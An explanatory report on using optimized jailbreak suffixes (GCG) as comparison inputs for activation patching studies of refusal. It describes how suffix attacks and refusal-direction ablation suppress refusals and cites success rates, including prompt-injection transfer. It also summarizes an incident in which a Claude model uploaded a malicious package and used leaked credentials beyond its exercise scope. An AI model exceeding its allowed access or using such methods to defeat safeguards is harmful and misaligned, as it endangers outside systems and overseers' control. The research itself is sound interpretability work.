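# Optimized jailbreak prompts as comparison inputs for activation patching

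## Activation patching, optimized suffixes and the question about them

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two different inputs, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If copying the values at one location changes the output a lot, that location matters to whatever distinguishes the two inputs. Researchers have used the method to trace how language models recall facts and do arithmetic, and more recently to study why models refuse some requests and comply with others.

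In studies of refusal, one of the two inputs is often a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks come from a program that searches for a string that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request. The resulting string, called an optimized suffix, is usually unreadable. It is a convenient comparison input because the request stays the same and only the string changes. However, such strings almost never appear in ordinary use, so a patching experiment that relies on one may reveal the mechanism behind the model's ordinary unwanted behaviour, or only the mechanism through which the attack works.

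### From a request to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule for one layer is:

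new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, attention heads assign weights to the current token and the earlier ones, then add in a weighted mix of their vectors. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately, so only attention brings in information from earlier tokens. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) bases its analysis on this. If a string at the end of a prompt changes how the reply begins, its influence has to travel through attention, and a researcher can look for it there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities, selects a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

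A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Software first wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the system's instructions, the user's text and the model's reply begin. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers separate one party's text from another's, since nothing in the architecture does. The template tokens between the end of the user's text and the start of the reply are especially useful to a researcher. They are identical for every prompt, so two runs match there even when the requests differ, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the last of them.

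Developers give chat models further training so that they decline harmful requests. This refusal training adjusts the weights of the existing network rather than adding a separate module that could be inspected on its own. It makes replies more likely to start with phrases such as "I'm sorry" and less likely to start with phrases such as "Sure". Earlier research that Ben-Tov and colleagues cite found that the training acts mainly on the first few tokens of the reply. Some of the internal mechanism is still fairly simple, since many models have a refusal direction, a direction in activation space whose removal stops refusals.

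### The patching procedure

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with a geography example. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which components process the landmark.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest and match in everything else, here "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They form the contrast pair.
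2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt, the donor, and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, the recipient, and record the output.
4. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place (say, the MLP output of a middle layer at the last token of the landmark's name) overwrite the activation with the stored one. All later layers now compute with the foreign value.
5. Compare the output with that of the unpatched run, and repeat for every other place of interest.

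If patching makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", the copied activations carried information about the landmark. They can range from a single neuron to the whole residual stream at one layer and position. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so components that process only these shared features behave alike in the two runs, and copying their activations has no effect. Controlling for shared features is the main advantage of patching over switching components off, but it also means that a result concerns only the difference between the two prompts.

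To compare places with one another, a researcher needs a number. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend scoring each run by a difference of logits and then putting the result on a common scale:

normalized effect = (patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)

Suppose the score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The donor run on the Louvre scores 6, the recipient run on the Colosseum scores −4, and the patched run scores 1. The effect is (1 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.5, so copying that activation moved the score halfway from the recipient's to the donor's. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means the patched score matches the donor's. The effect is negative when a patch pushes the output further from the donor's answer, and Zhang and Nanda found that scoring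 by plain probability can miss the components that cause this. In a study of refusal, the score might be the logit of a compliant opening minus that of a refusing one. Some researchers instead let the model write its full reply and count how often a classifier rates it harmful.

When a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request with an optimized suffix, a researcher can copy activations between the two runs in either direction. Copying an activation from the refused run into the run with the suffix tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the refusal. Copying in the other direction tests whether the refusal depended on the overwritten activation.

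The two directions of patching can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Copying in activations from a run on random words breaks the completion, whether they replace the head's output, the neuron's output or the vector of either word. When activations from the "Nobel Peace" run are copied into the random-word run instead, only the neuron's output restores the completion, because the head and the word "Peace" each supply half of what the neuron needs. The pattern reverses when either of two components can produce the completion alone. Restoring one is then enough, while breaking one has little effect because the other compensates. Real models contain such backups, and in one case that Heimersheim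 and Nanda report, they compensated for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed.

An activation copied from layer 20 already contains the results of the first 19 layers. If patching a late layer has a large restoring effect, the decision may therefore have been formed earlier and only passed through that layer.

### What the suffix search optimizes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known search method for suffixes. GCG looks for a suffix that maximizes the probability of an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The objective does not include the harmful content itself. GCG relies on the model's tendency to comply once its reply has begun by agreeing. The search uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing each token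 would alter the probability of the opening, proposes replacements based on those estimates, and keeps the ones that work best.

This objective doesn't reward grammar or sense, so the strings are a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of code. Some of the tokens are unnecessary. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made the model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular harmless continuation, and then deleted tokens one at a time. In 73.2% of the prompts, they could remove at least one token without changing the continuation, and on average they removed 2.6 of the ten. They explain that the search fixes the length in advance and has to fill every slot. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers, which could be replaced with any of hundreds of unrelated tokens to the same effect, and others were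 keywords loosely related to the meaning of the output.

Optimized suffixes are practical for interpretability work because every prompt has the same layout, with the request first, then the suffix, then the template tokens. A researcher can replace the suffix with a control (a random or ineffective string of the same length) without moving any other token. Handwritten jailbreaks often embed the request in a story or role-play, which leaves few positions to match between runs. Optimized suffixes are also easy to produce in bulk. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to obtain nearly 900,000 prompts.

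The strings are also attractive because they flip the model's behaviour reliably, but only for combinations of request and suffix that a researcher has already seen succeed. In the same collection, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Patching experiments generally use these selected combinations, so their results apply to attacks that worked, not to everything the search finds.

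In 2023, suffixes optimized on two versions of the open model Vicuna also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Results on later models are much more uneven. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models and had GPT-4o judge whether the replies were harmful. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded in 62.6% of cases on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. The models come from three developers, so they differ in more than size. Counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success would have raised the Qwen figure to 93.3%. In a patching study, a score based on the opening words can therefore count a jailbreak as successful when the full reply contains nothing harmful.

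Hofer and colleagues tested GCG on a related task, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. The attack succeeded about 24% of the time on Qwen3-4B. Strings that had worked on that model succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GCG needs a model's weights, which outsiders do not have for GPT-5 or Claude, and a developer that ran the search on its own model, rather than reusing strings from another, might do considerably better. Patching also needs the weights, so published comparisons come from open models, most of them small, and applying their findings to the largest systems is for now an extrapolation.

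### What an auditor may want to locate

An auditor may examine a model's internals to find out why the model refuses a request but answers it once someone adds a string. In this case, the auditor is studying the attack itself. If the attack works through an unusual mechanism in the network, that mechanism is what the auditor wants to find, and a defence that blocks it is successful.

A different aim is to explain why a model misbehaves when nobody is attacking it. The simplest case is compliance with a plain harmful request. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models were working on security exercises against fictional targets, with the usual cyber safeguards off. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration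 had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, which nobody had jailbroken, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. When investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The investigators also edited the transcript at chosen points and let the model continue from there. Hints that the internet was real changed what the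 model wrote but had little effect on what it did. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reduced the rate of uploads by the original route to zero. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the transcript, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A search of the training data found no single root cause.

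These edits already resemble the first step of a patching experiment. They produce a contrast pair from the failure itself, with one transcript after which Mythos 5 stops and a nearly identical one after which it continues, and the text of both is readable. An optimized suffix that breaks the model's refusal of some other request is a much less direct tool. It could help explain the PyPI incident only if the two behaviours share an internal cause, and there is no obvious reason to assume they do. The case for using a suffix is stronger when the failure that occurs without an attack is simply compliance, because the outward behaviour is then the same and only the input differs, although the same reply can still have different internal causes.

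### Two readings of a suffix result

On one reading, the suffix exposes a mechanism that the model also uses on ordinary inputs. An attack string doesn't change the weights, so it can only trigger computation that training already made possible. If the network has an internal switch between complying and refusing, a search for compliance is likely to find it, and an auditor can then use patching to locate it. The analysis by Rakotonirina and colleagues gives this some support. Most pairs of adjacent tokens in their optimized prompts never occur in the model's training corpus, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was about as common as pairs in natural text. Some of their deletions and substitutions also had similar effects on ordinary sentences, so they conclude that such prompts arise from how language models process text in general.

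The suffix may instead work through computations that ordinary inputs do not use. The search can exploit any quirk of the network that raises the probability of "Sure", including quirks that no natural sentence would trigger. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared human-written and machine-generated prompts on factual questions, using two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. They measured how far different prompts activated the same MLP units, on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same type overlapped by 33 to 66, and prompts of different types by only 13 to 26. Human prompts with similar activations tended to give the same answers, but this relation almost disappeared between human prompts and optimized token strings, which suggests that the models reached the same answers by different means. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominate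 the computation at the template tokens to a degree that is rare with other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks.

The papers by Kervadec and Rakotonirina come from the same group in Barcelona, and all three people who wrote the earlier one also worked on the later one. Their results are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the later study changed the prompts and observed the output, while the earlier one compared activations without intervening on them. Units can differ between two runs without affecting the answer. Neither study looked at refusal. The Pythia model had no refusal training to overcome, and the OPT models were small even in 2023. The overlap between prompt types was somewhat higher in the larger of the two OPT models, a trend that may or may not continue with scale.

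Both readings may also be true of the same attack at different depths. A suffix could affect the early layers in a way that no ordinary sentence does and still end up changing a late component that governs compliance on every input. Patching would then find something of general importance at the late component and a peculiarity of the attack in the earlier layers. The patching scores would not distinguish the two, since both could show an effect of 0.8. To tell them apart, a researcher has to run a transfer test, which means intervening on the component found with the suffix while the model processes inputs that contain no suffix, and checking whether the behaviour changes there as well.

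## What a suffix comparison can locate by construction

The choice of contrast pair determines part of a patching result. Patching has no effect wherever the two runs have identical activations. If the prompts differ only by a string added near the end of one, a researcher can work out where the activations will be identical before running the model.

### Why patching the request has no effect

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which attention never draws on later tokens. This restriction is known as the causal mask. A plain request and the same request with a suffix have these layouts:

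plain: opening markers, request, template tokens

attacked: opening markers, request, suffix, template tokens

Suppose the request ends at position k. The activations up to that point are the same in both runs, by the following argument.

1. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and, in some models, on the position's number. Both prompts have the same tokens at positions 1 to k, so these vectors match.
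2. Suppose the vectors at positions 1 to k match after some layer. In the next layer, the attention output at any of these positions depends only on vectors at that position and before it, which all match. The MLP output depends only on the vector at the position itself. The new vectors therefore match as well.
3. Repeating step 2 extends the result to every layer.

Patching at any position before the suffix replaces a vector with an identical one. The patched score therefore equals the recipient's score, and the normalized effect is exactly 0, in either direction and for any component. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about GCG, that a suffix cannot alter what the model computed while reading the request before it. They also patched between pairs such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", where the tokens before the changed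 word must have no effect, and they use that zero to check the set-up. In a suffix experiment, a clearly non-zero effect on the request tokens would mean that there is a bug or that the tokenizer merged the end of the request with the start of the suffix.

The zero effect at the request tokens is not evidence about whether refusal depends on them. The model has to process the request to refuse it, and copying in activations from a harmless request at the same positions may well change the reply. A plot of the effect at each position would be blank over the request even if refusal were determined at the harmful word, so the blank area could lead an auditor to conclude, without support, that refusal is determined only at the end of the prompt.

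This result holds only for text added after the request. Text placed before the request can change every later activation, including those of the request itself. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) compares a harmful prompt on its own with the same prompt under a system prompt that elicits compliance, so patching the request tokens can have an effect. Two jailbreaks could therefore produce quite different maps of the network because one comes before the request and the other after it.

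With a suffix, the effect can appear only in the suffix itself, the template tokens or the reply. The suffix tokens have no counterpart in the plain prompt, so before the reply starts, a one-to-one comparison of the plain and attacked prompts can show an effect only at the template tokens. Finding the effect there is therefore not a discovery, although finding which layers and components are involved may be.

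Some effects at the template tokens are also certain in advance. Ben-Tov and colleagues assembled 300 pairs of attacks, each pairing a failed and a successful attack on the same instruction. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens, in all layers, from the successful run into the failed one. Both prompts have the same template tokens, and only attention brings in information from other positions. Copying all the attention outputs therefore makes the vectors at those positions match the successful run, and the first token of the reply has the same probabilities as in that run. The experiment can still show whether the rest of the reply follows, since later tokens can attend to the failed suffix, which remains in the prompt.

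### A toy model of refusal

A small invented model shows what this means for finding causes. Let the model refuse whenever a refusal score r is above 0, with

r = h − e − n

Here h is the harm signal that the model extracts from the request, e is the effect of an optimized suffix, and n is an ordinary weakness, such as a style of wording that refusal training covered poorly. Consider three runs:

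| | h | e | n | r | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
| Attacked request | 4 | 5 | 0 | −1 | Complies |
| Unattacked failure | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 | Complies |

A researcher now copies one quantity at a time from the plain run into each of the two runs in which the model complies. The refusal score becomes:

| Quantity copied | r in the attacked run | r in the unattacked failure |
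|---|---|---|
| h | −1 | −1 |
| e | 4 | −1 |
| n | −1 | 4 |
| r | 4 | 4 |

Patching identifies e in the attacked run and n in the unattacked failure. It doesn't identify h in either case, because h is 4 in every run. Yet the refusal depends on h, since setting h to 0 in the plain run reduces r to 0 and the model no longer refuses.

Copying r repairs both runs. A researcher who patched only r would find an effect of 1 in each and might report that the attack and the ordinary failure share a mechanism. They do share the last step, but removing e would leave the ordinary failure unchanged. In a real network, some late overlap is unavoidable because everything that influences the first token of the reply passes through the final vector at the last position. Copying that vector therefore always reproduces the donor's first-token probabilities. A shared component is informative only if it lies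 upstream of the point where all paths meet.

The toy model leaves out at least two complications. First, an attack may block the harm signal instead of outweighing it. Suppose the template tokens receive g × h, where g is normally 1 and the suffix reduces it to 0. Patching the request tokens would still have no effect, but copying the received signal at the template tokens would restore the refusal. Whether the same patch repairs an unattacked failure depends on whether g is low there too. Second, a real unattacked failure usually involves a different request from the refused one, so the two requests may differ in h as well as n, and patching could pick up both differences.

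### What different contrast pairs trace

Patching traces only the difference between two prompts, so how a researcher alters a prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list ways to alter the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Replacing the names while keeping the grammar shows where the model represents the names. Changing the prompt to "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to" traces the value of the answer but not its position, because the answer changes to "John" but is still the second name.

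Zhang and Nanda measured how much this matters, using the same task and the small model GPT-2. Earlier research had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output and four that keep them from choosing the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and scored by logit difference, patching detected three of the four suppressing heads but only one of the three copying heads. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, patching detected all three copying heads and none of the suppressing ones. Both results are correct, but a study that used only one of these changes would have missed about half of these heads. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, accordingly write that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task".

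Research on refusal and jailbreaks uses four main contrast pairs. The last column of the table lists which part of the toy model each pair can reveal.

| Contrast pair | Held fixed | Allowed to vary | Can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless request | Sentence form; neither has an attack | Topic, harmfulness, refusal | h |
| Plain and attacked request | The request | Any added text, prompt length, the attack | e, mixed with effects of added text |
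| Control suffix and optimized suffix | The request, the length, the place of each template token | Which tokens the suffix contains | e, relative to that control |
| Failed suffix and successful suffix | The request and the search method | Whether the attack works | The part of e that separates success from failure |

Only the comparison of harmful and harmless requests varies the harm signal, but it also varies the subject matter. A component that distinguishes explosives from baking will show up even if it has nothing to do with refusal. Saadatinia and colleagues chose their system-prompt pair for this reason, arguing that activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts mostly capture content.

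A plain request and the same request with an attack suffix share a topic but differ in length. Any added text, even a harmless sentence, gives the template tokens more material to attend to and moves them further from the request. A control suffix of equal length removes the difference in length. The choice of control matters, because a row of exclamation marks, a string of random words and a sentence about history are unusual in different ways. Ben-Tov and colleagues used all three kinds of text when they compared optimized suffixes with other additions.

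The control must also leave the refusal in place. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits (the sets of components that carry out a task), separates altered prompts that change the answer from those that preserve it. Prompts that change the answer can locate a mechanism, while those that preserve it are for testing whether a mechanism already found survives a superficial change. The toolkit warns users when their pair of prompts contains no difference to trace. The model refuses both a plain request and the same request with an ineffective suffix, so this pair has almost no difference in score to restore, and calculating the normalized effect would mean dividing by a number near zero.

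Comparing failed and successful suffixes controls for the most variables, because both strings are unreadable and can come from the same search. Ben-Tov and colleagues graded replies from 0 to 1 with a classifier, counted scores of at least 0.65 as successes and scores up to 0.35 as failures, and labelled the rest as borderline. Their 300 failed attacks used either random suffixes or GCG suffixes, so their experiment combines two of the pairs in the table.

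A failed suffix may still produce most of the drop in refusal score that a successful one does. Suppose two suffixes both lower the score from 4 to 1 in the same way, and the successful one lowers it further, to −1, in some other way. Patching between them finds only the source of the last 2 points. Comparing each suffix with a control would also reveal the source of the 3-point drop they share.

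In the toy model, n is 0 in all four pairs, so no combination of them can identify an ordinary weakness. Identifying one requires a pair in which the model fails without being attacked, such as a harmful request that it accepts and a similar one that it refuses.

### Matching tokens when lengths differ

To copy an activation from one prompt to another, a researcher has to specify which token positions correspond. Zhang and Nanda kept positions aligned by replacing key words with others of the same token length, and they assembled 145 such prompt pairs for factual recall. Suffix studies can do the same with an equal-length control. When the comparison is a plain request, the natural solution is to count positions back from the end, so that each template token lines up with its counterpart.

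Other designs need a different way to match positions between runs. Hu and colleagues aligned 40 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the word that made the request harmful. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) handles prompts of unequal length by defining the patched positions within the model's response. Patching two selected groups of response tokens together recovered 16.2% of the difference between the runs in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% in a Qwen3-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These percentages would be hard to judge without the paper's comparison patches of equally many randomly chosen tokens, which recovered between about a half and an eighth as much.

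Experiments by Wong and colleagues on multiple-choice questions show how much the matching can matter. Their prompts listed four colours labelled A to D, and in one version they moved the correct colour to a different letter. They copied the whole residual-stream vector at the line break after an option, matching options between the prompts either by colour or by letter. On a scale where 1 is full restoration, the patch in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.70 when they matched by colour and 0.18 when they matched by letter. In Qwen3-8B, matching by letter scored higher, at 0.91 against 0.71 by colour. When they copied only a single direction associated with correctness, matching by letter scored higher in Llama too, at 0.75 against −0.28 by colour.

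A researcher could have published any one of these numbers alone as the causal importance of the line break. Optimized suffixes largely avoid this problem, whereas with a role-play jailbreak, a low score may only mean that the researcher paired the wrong tokens.

### Off-distribution inputs and activations

A contrast pair can also give misleading results if it disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the property of interest. Zhang and Nanda tested this by comparing two ways of altering a prompt. Replacing a key word with a similar one leaves an ordinary sentence, while adding random noise to the key word's vector produces an input that never occurred in training.

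On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers, two to five times as high as the peak with word replacement. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a later year, the two methods picked out mostly different attention heads. The heads found with word replacement largely agreed with earlier, more detailed studies, but Zhang and Nanda described the results with noise as extremely noisy.

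They looked for the reason in the task with John and Mary. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept this pattern and only reversed the roles of the two names. With noise, the heads gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that suppress the repeated name recovered the full normalized logit difference after word replacement (1.04), but less than half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently damaged something else that the patch did not repair.

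Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and the effect reversed on addition and subtraction in the larger model GPT-J, where word replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to four times. They do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory, but their experiments show that a researcher can change the apparent location of a mechanism by changing only how unnatural the comparison input is.

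An optimized suffix falls somewhere between these two cases. It consists of real tokens, so each starting vector appeared in the model's training, but the sequence is unlike anything in normal text. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives a standard argument for patching, which is that it sets components only to values they would take on some input, unlike methods that add noise or insert constants. This is still true with a suffix pair, but the argument is weaker because the input may be one that only an attacker would write.

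Even when both inputs are natural, the patched run can be unnatural, because it combines parts of two runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that lie within a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They also measured the effects of three common intervention methods in trained models, and all three produced activations that diverged from the natural distribution.

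Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how it can cause harm. The network has three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive, and it answers "A" when their outputs sum to more than 0. Every natural A input activates the first or second unit. The researchers added the average difference between A inputs and B inputs to each of two B inputs. The answer changed to "A" both times, as it would if the intervention had found how the network recognizes A. For one input, however, the change came entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates.

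In the constructed network, the intervention activates the silent pathway, but a suffix search could conceivably find text that activates such a pathway without any intervention. Patching would then describe the attacked run correctly, though the component it located would play no part in any ordinary failure.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score replies during training, turns the concern into a routine check. It records each component's normal activations, measures how far a patched activation is from them, and warns if the distance is large and the patch also changes the output appreciably. Grant and colleagues use constructed examples to show that large patching effects can be spurious, but they don't estimate how common this is. The library's documentation overstates their result by crediting them with finding that a non-trivial fraction of large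 effects are spurious. The check also depends on what counts as normal. If the reference set contains only ordinary prompts, many activations in an attacked run could trigger the warning before any patching, and that would be worth reporting too.

### Three checks on a localization

The simplest check is to repeat the experiment with a control suffix, an ineffective string of the same length attached to the same request. If a component changes just as much under the control, the change comes from added text in general and cannot explain the jailbreak. Using several kinds of control makes the result less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. In the toy model, a component that passes this check belongs to e. The check cannot show that the component matters when there is no attack.

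Another check is whether different contrast pairs lead to the same component, but the weight this agreement deserves depends on how the pairs differ. Comparing successful attacks with plain requests, control suffixes and failed suffixes could identify e all three times because each comparison contains the same kind of attack. Agreement between one of these comparisons and a pair with no optimized string would be much stronger evidence, provided that it occurs before the late layers, where the paths have to meet anyway.

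When two comparisons locate different components, the disagreement is hard to interpret. Saadatinia and colleagues searched the model Gemma-2-2B for connections between internal features that were more frequent on toxic prompts than on a contrast set, and then changed only the contrast set. Their method uses features that are active together rather than patching, but it also requires choosing a comparison. With ordinary web text as the contrast, the overlap with the original set of connections was only 0.07, where 1 means identical sets. Redrawing the examples at random was enough to lower the overlap to 0.43. Yet the interventions built from the original and web-text sets pointed in broadly similar directions, and both reduced toxicity. The contrast mattered more for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The original prompts were multiple-choice questions, and when the contrast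 texts were in another format, the resulting intervention had no effect.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the question with a patching-based method in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted looked specialized for common or rare tokens, but the connections that seemed specialized also helped when tested on the other kinds of token. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms in those models.

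*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ESM-3, a model of protein sequences. It used four kinds of altered sequence to search for the circuit that detects repeated segments, then tested each resulting circuit on the other three kinds. The kind of alteration affected the circuit's size more than its underlying mechanism.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) are less optimistic in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. In GPT-2 small, prompts that tested the same point of grammar with different sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different templates, and that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the number of templates is unlimited. If they are right, an optimized suffix and an ordinary failure could easily involve different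 components, since they differ much more than two sentence templates do. But overlap measures only structure, and Makou and colleagues found low overlap between circuits that turned out to be interchangeable. Comparing the components found with and without a suffix therefore can't establish whether the mechanisms differ.

The transfer test checks whether a component found with the suffix also affects ordinary failures, where the model accepts harmful requests without any attack. The researcher overwrites the component in these failures with its value from similar requests that the model refuses. If refusals return, the component has some control over ordinary failures. In the toy model, e fails this test because it is already 0 in the unattacked failure, so resetting it to 0 changes nothing.

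A positive result needs a comparison with harmless requests. In the toy model, adding 5 to r repairs the unattacked failure, but it also makes the model refuse a harmless request with h = 0. Resetting n to 0 repairs the failure without changing the response to the harmless request. An intervention that makes a model refuse everything shows a way to produce refusals, but this is a much weaker result than identifying the cause of a failure.

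How much a negative result shows depends on how small an effect the test could detect. Makou and colleagues calculated that their test would reliably detect a specialized advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. Such precision may be harder to reach in studies of refusal, because a well-trained model accepts few plain harmful requests, and each accepted request needs a refused counterpart similar enough to patch from.

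## Attention shifted to the suffix in Qwen and Gemma

In small Qwen and Gemma models, a successful optimized suffix draws attention at the template tokens away from the request and towards itself. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how chat models refuse when they are not under attack, then used the result to examine one suffix in Qwen. Later work on Gemma provides stronger evidence about what the attack does because it covers more than a thousand suffixes and intervenes on the model.

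### Extracting the refusal direction

To find out how a suffix affects refusal, a researcher first needs a quantity inside the model that tracks refusal. Arditi and colleagues obtained one from prompts that contained no attack.

1. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and stored the residual stream at every layer, at each template token after the instruction.
2. At each of these places, they averaged the vectors for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Every difference was a candidate direction.
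3. They tested the candidates on 32 new instructions of each kind and kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal of the harmful instructions. Adding it also had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave the model's output on harmless instructions nearly unchanged.

The search skipped the last fifth of the layers in order to find a direction that acts earlier in the model's computation. A direction found in those last layers might only raise the probability of "I", the first word of many refusals. Averaging over many prompts cancels out the details of individual requests, but the difference still contains whatever the harmful instructions have in common, including their subject matter.

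To remove a direction r of length 1 from a vector x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

new x = x − (x · r) r

If r is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), then x · r is 3, and subtracting 3r from x leaves (0, 4). This subtraction was applied at every layer and position so that no component could pass the direction on to a later one.

The procedure worked in all 13 chat models tested, from five families and with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction cut the share of replies with a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a classifier rated safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

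The "refusal direction" is named for its effect when added or removed, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. One of their results makes this a serious possibility. They took directions from four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models, which have had no chat training and do not refuse. Harmful instructions still activated the direction far more than harmless ones did. Refusal training had apparently connected refusals to a representation the model already had. If a suffix lowers the activation along this direction, the model may therefore be less inclined to refuse, or it may be representing the request as less harmful.

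Later research has found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones, sets of directions that all control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and several pairs were close to 0. Steering the model along these different directions still produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Measuring along a single direction can therefore show that a suffix suppresses refusal, but it could miss part of the refusal signal that the suffix leaves intact.

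### One suffix in Qwen 1.8B

For the suffix study, Arditi and colleagues used their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They generated 100 suffixes of 20 tokens with GCG, each for a particular harmful behaviour, and chose the one that worked on a wide range of requests. They then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refuses, giving it each instruction once alone, once with the chosen suffix, and once with a new random suffix of the same length. They used 128 harmless instructions as a baseline.

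The cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction, measured in each layer at the last template token, was high for the plain requests and stayed high with a random suffix. With the optimized suffix, it fell to roughly the level of the harmless instructions. The random suffixes show that 20 extra tokens alone don't cause the drop.

To find the source of the drop, they calculated how much each attention head and MLP adds along the refusal direction. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so projecting that output onto the direction gives the component's direct contribution. They selected the eight heads that contributed most on plain harmful instructions. With the optimized suffix, these heads contributed much less, and their attention from the last template token shifted from the instruction to the suffix.

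The arithmetic of attention explains how this can happen even though the suffix cannot change the activations of the request. At the last template token, a head's contribution to the refusal direction is a weighted sum over earlier tokens:

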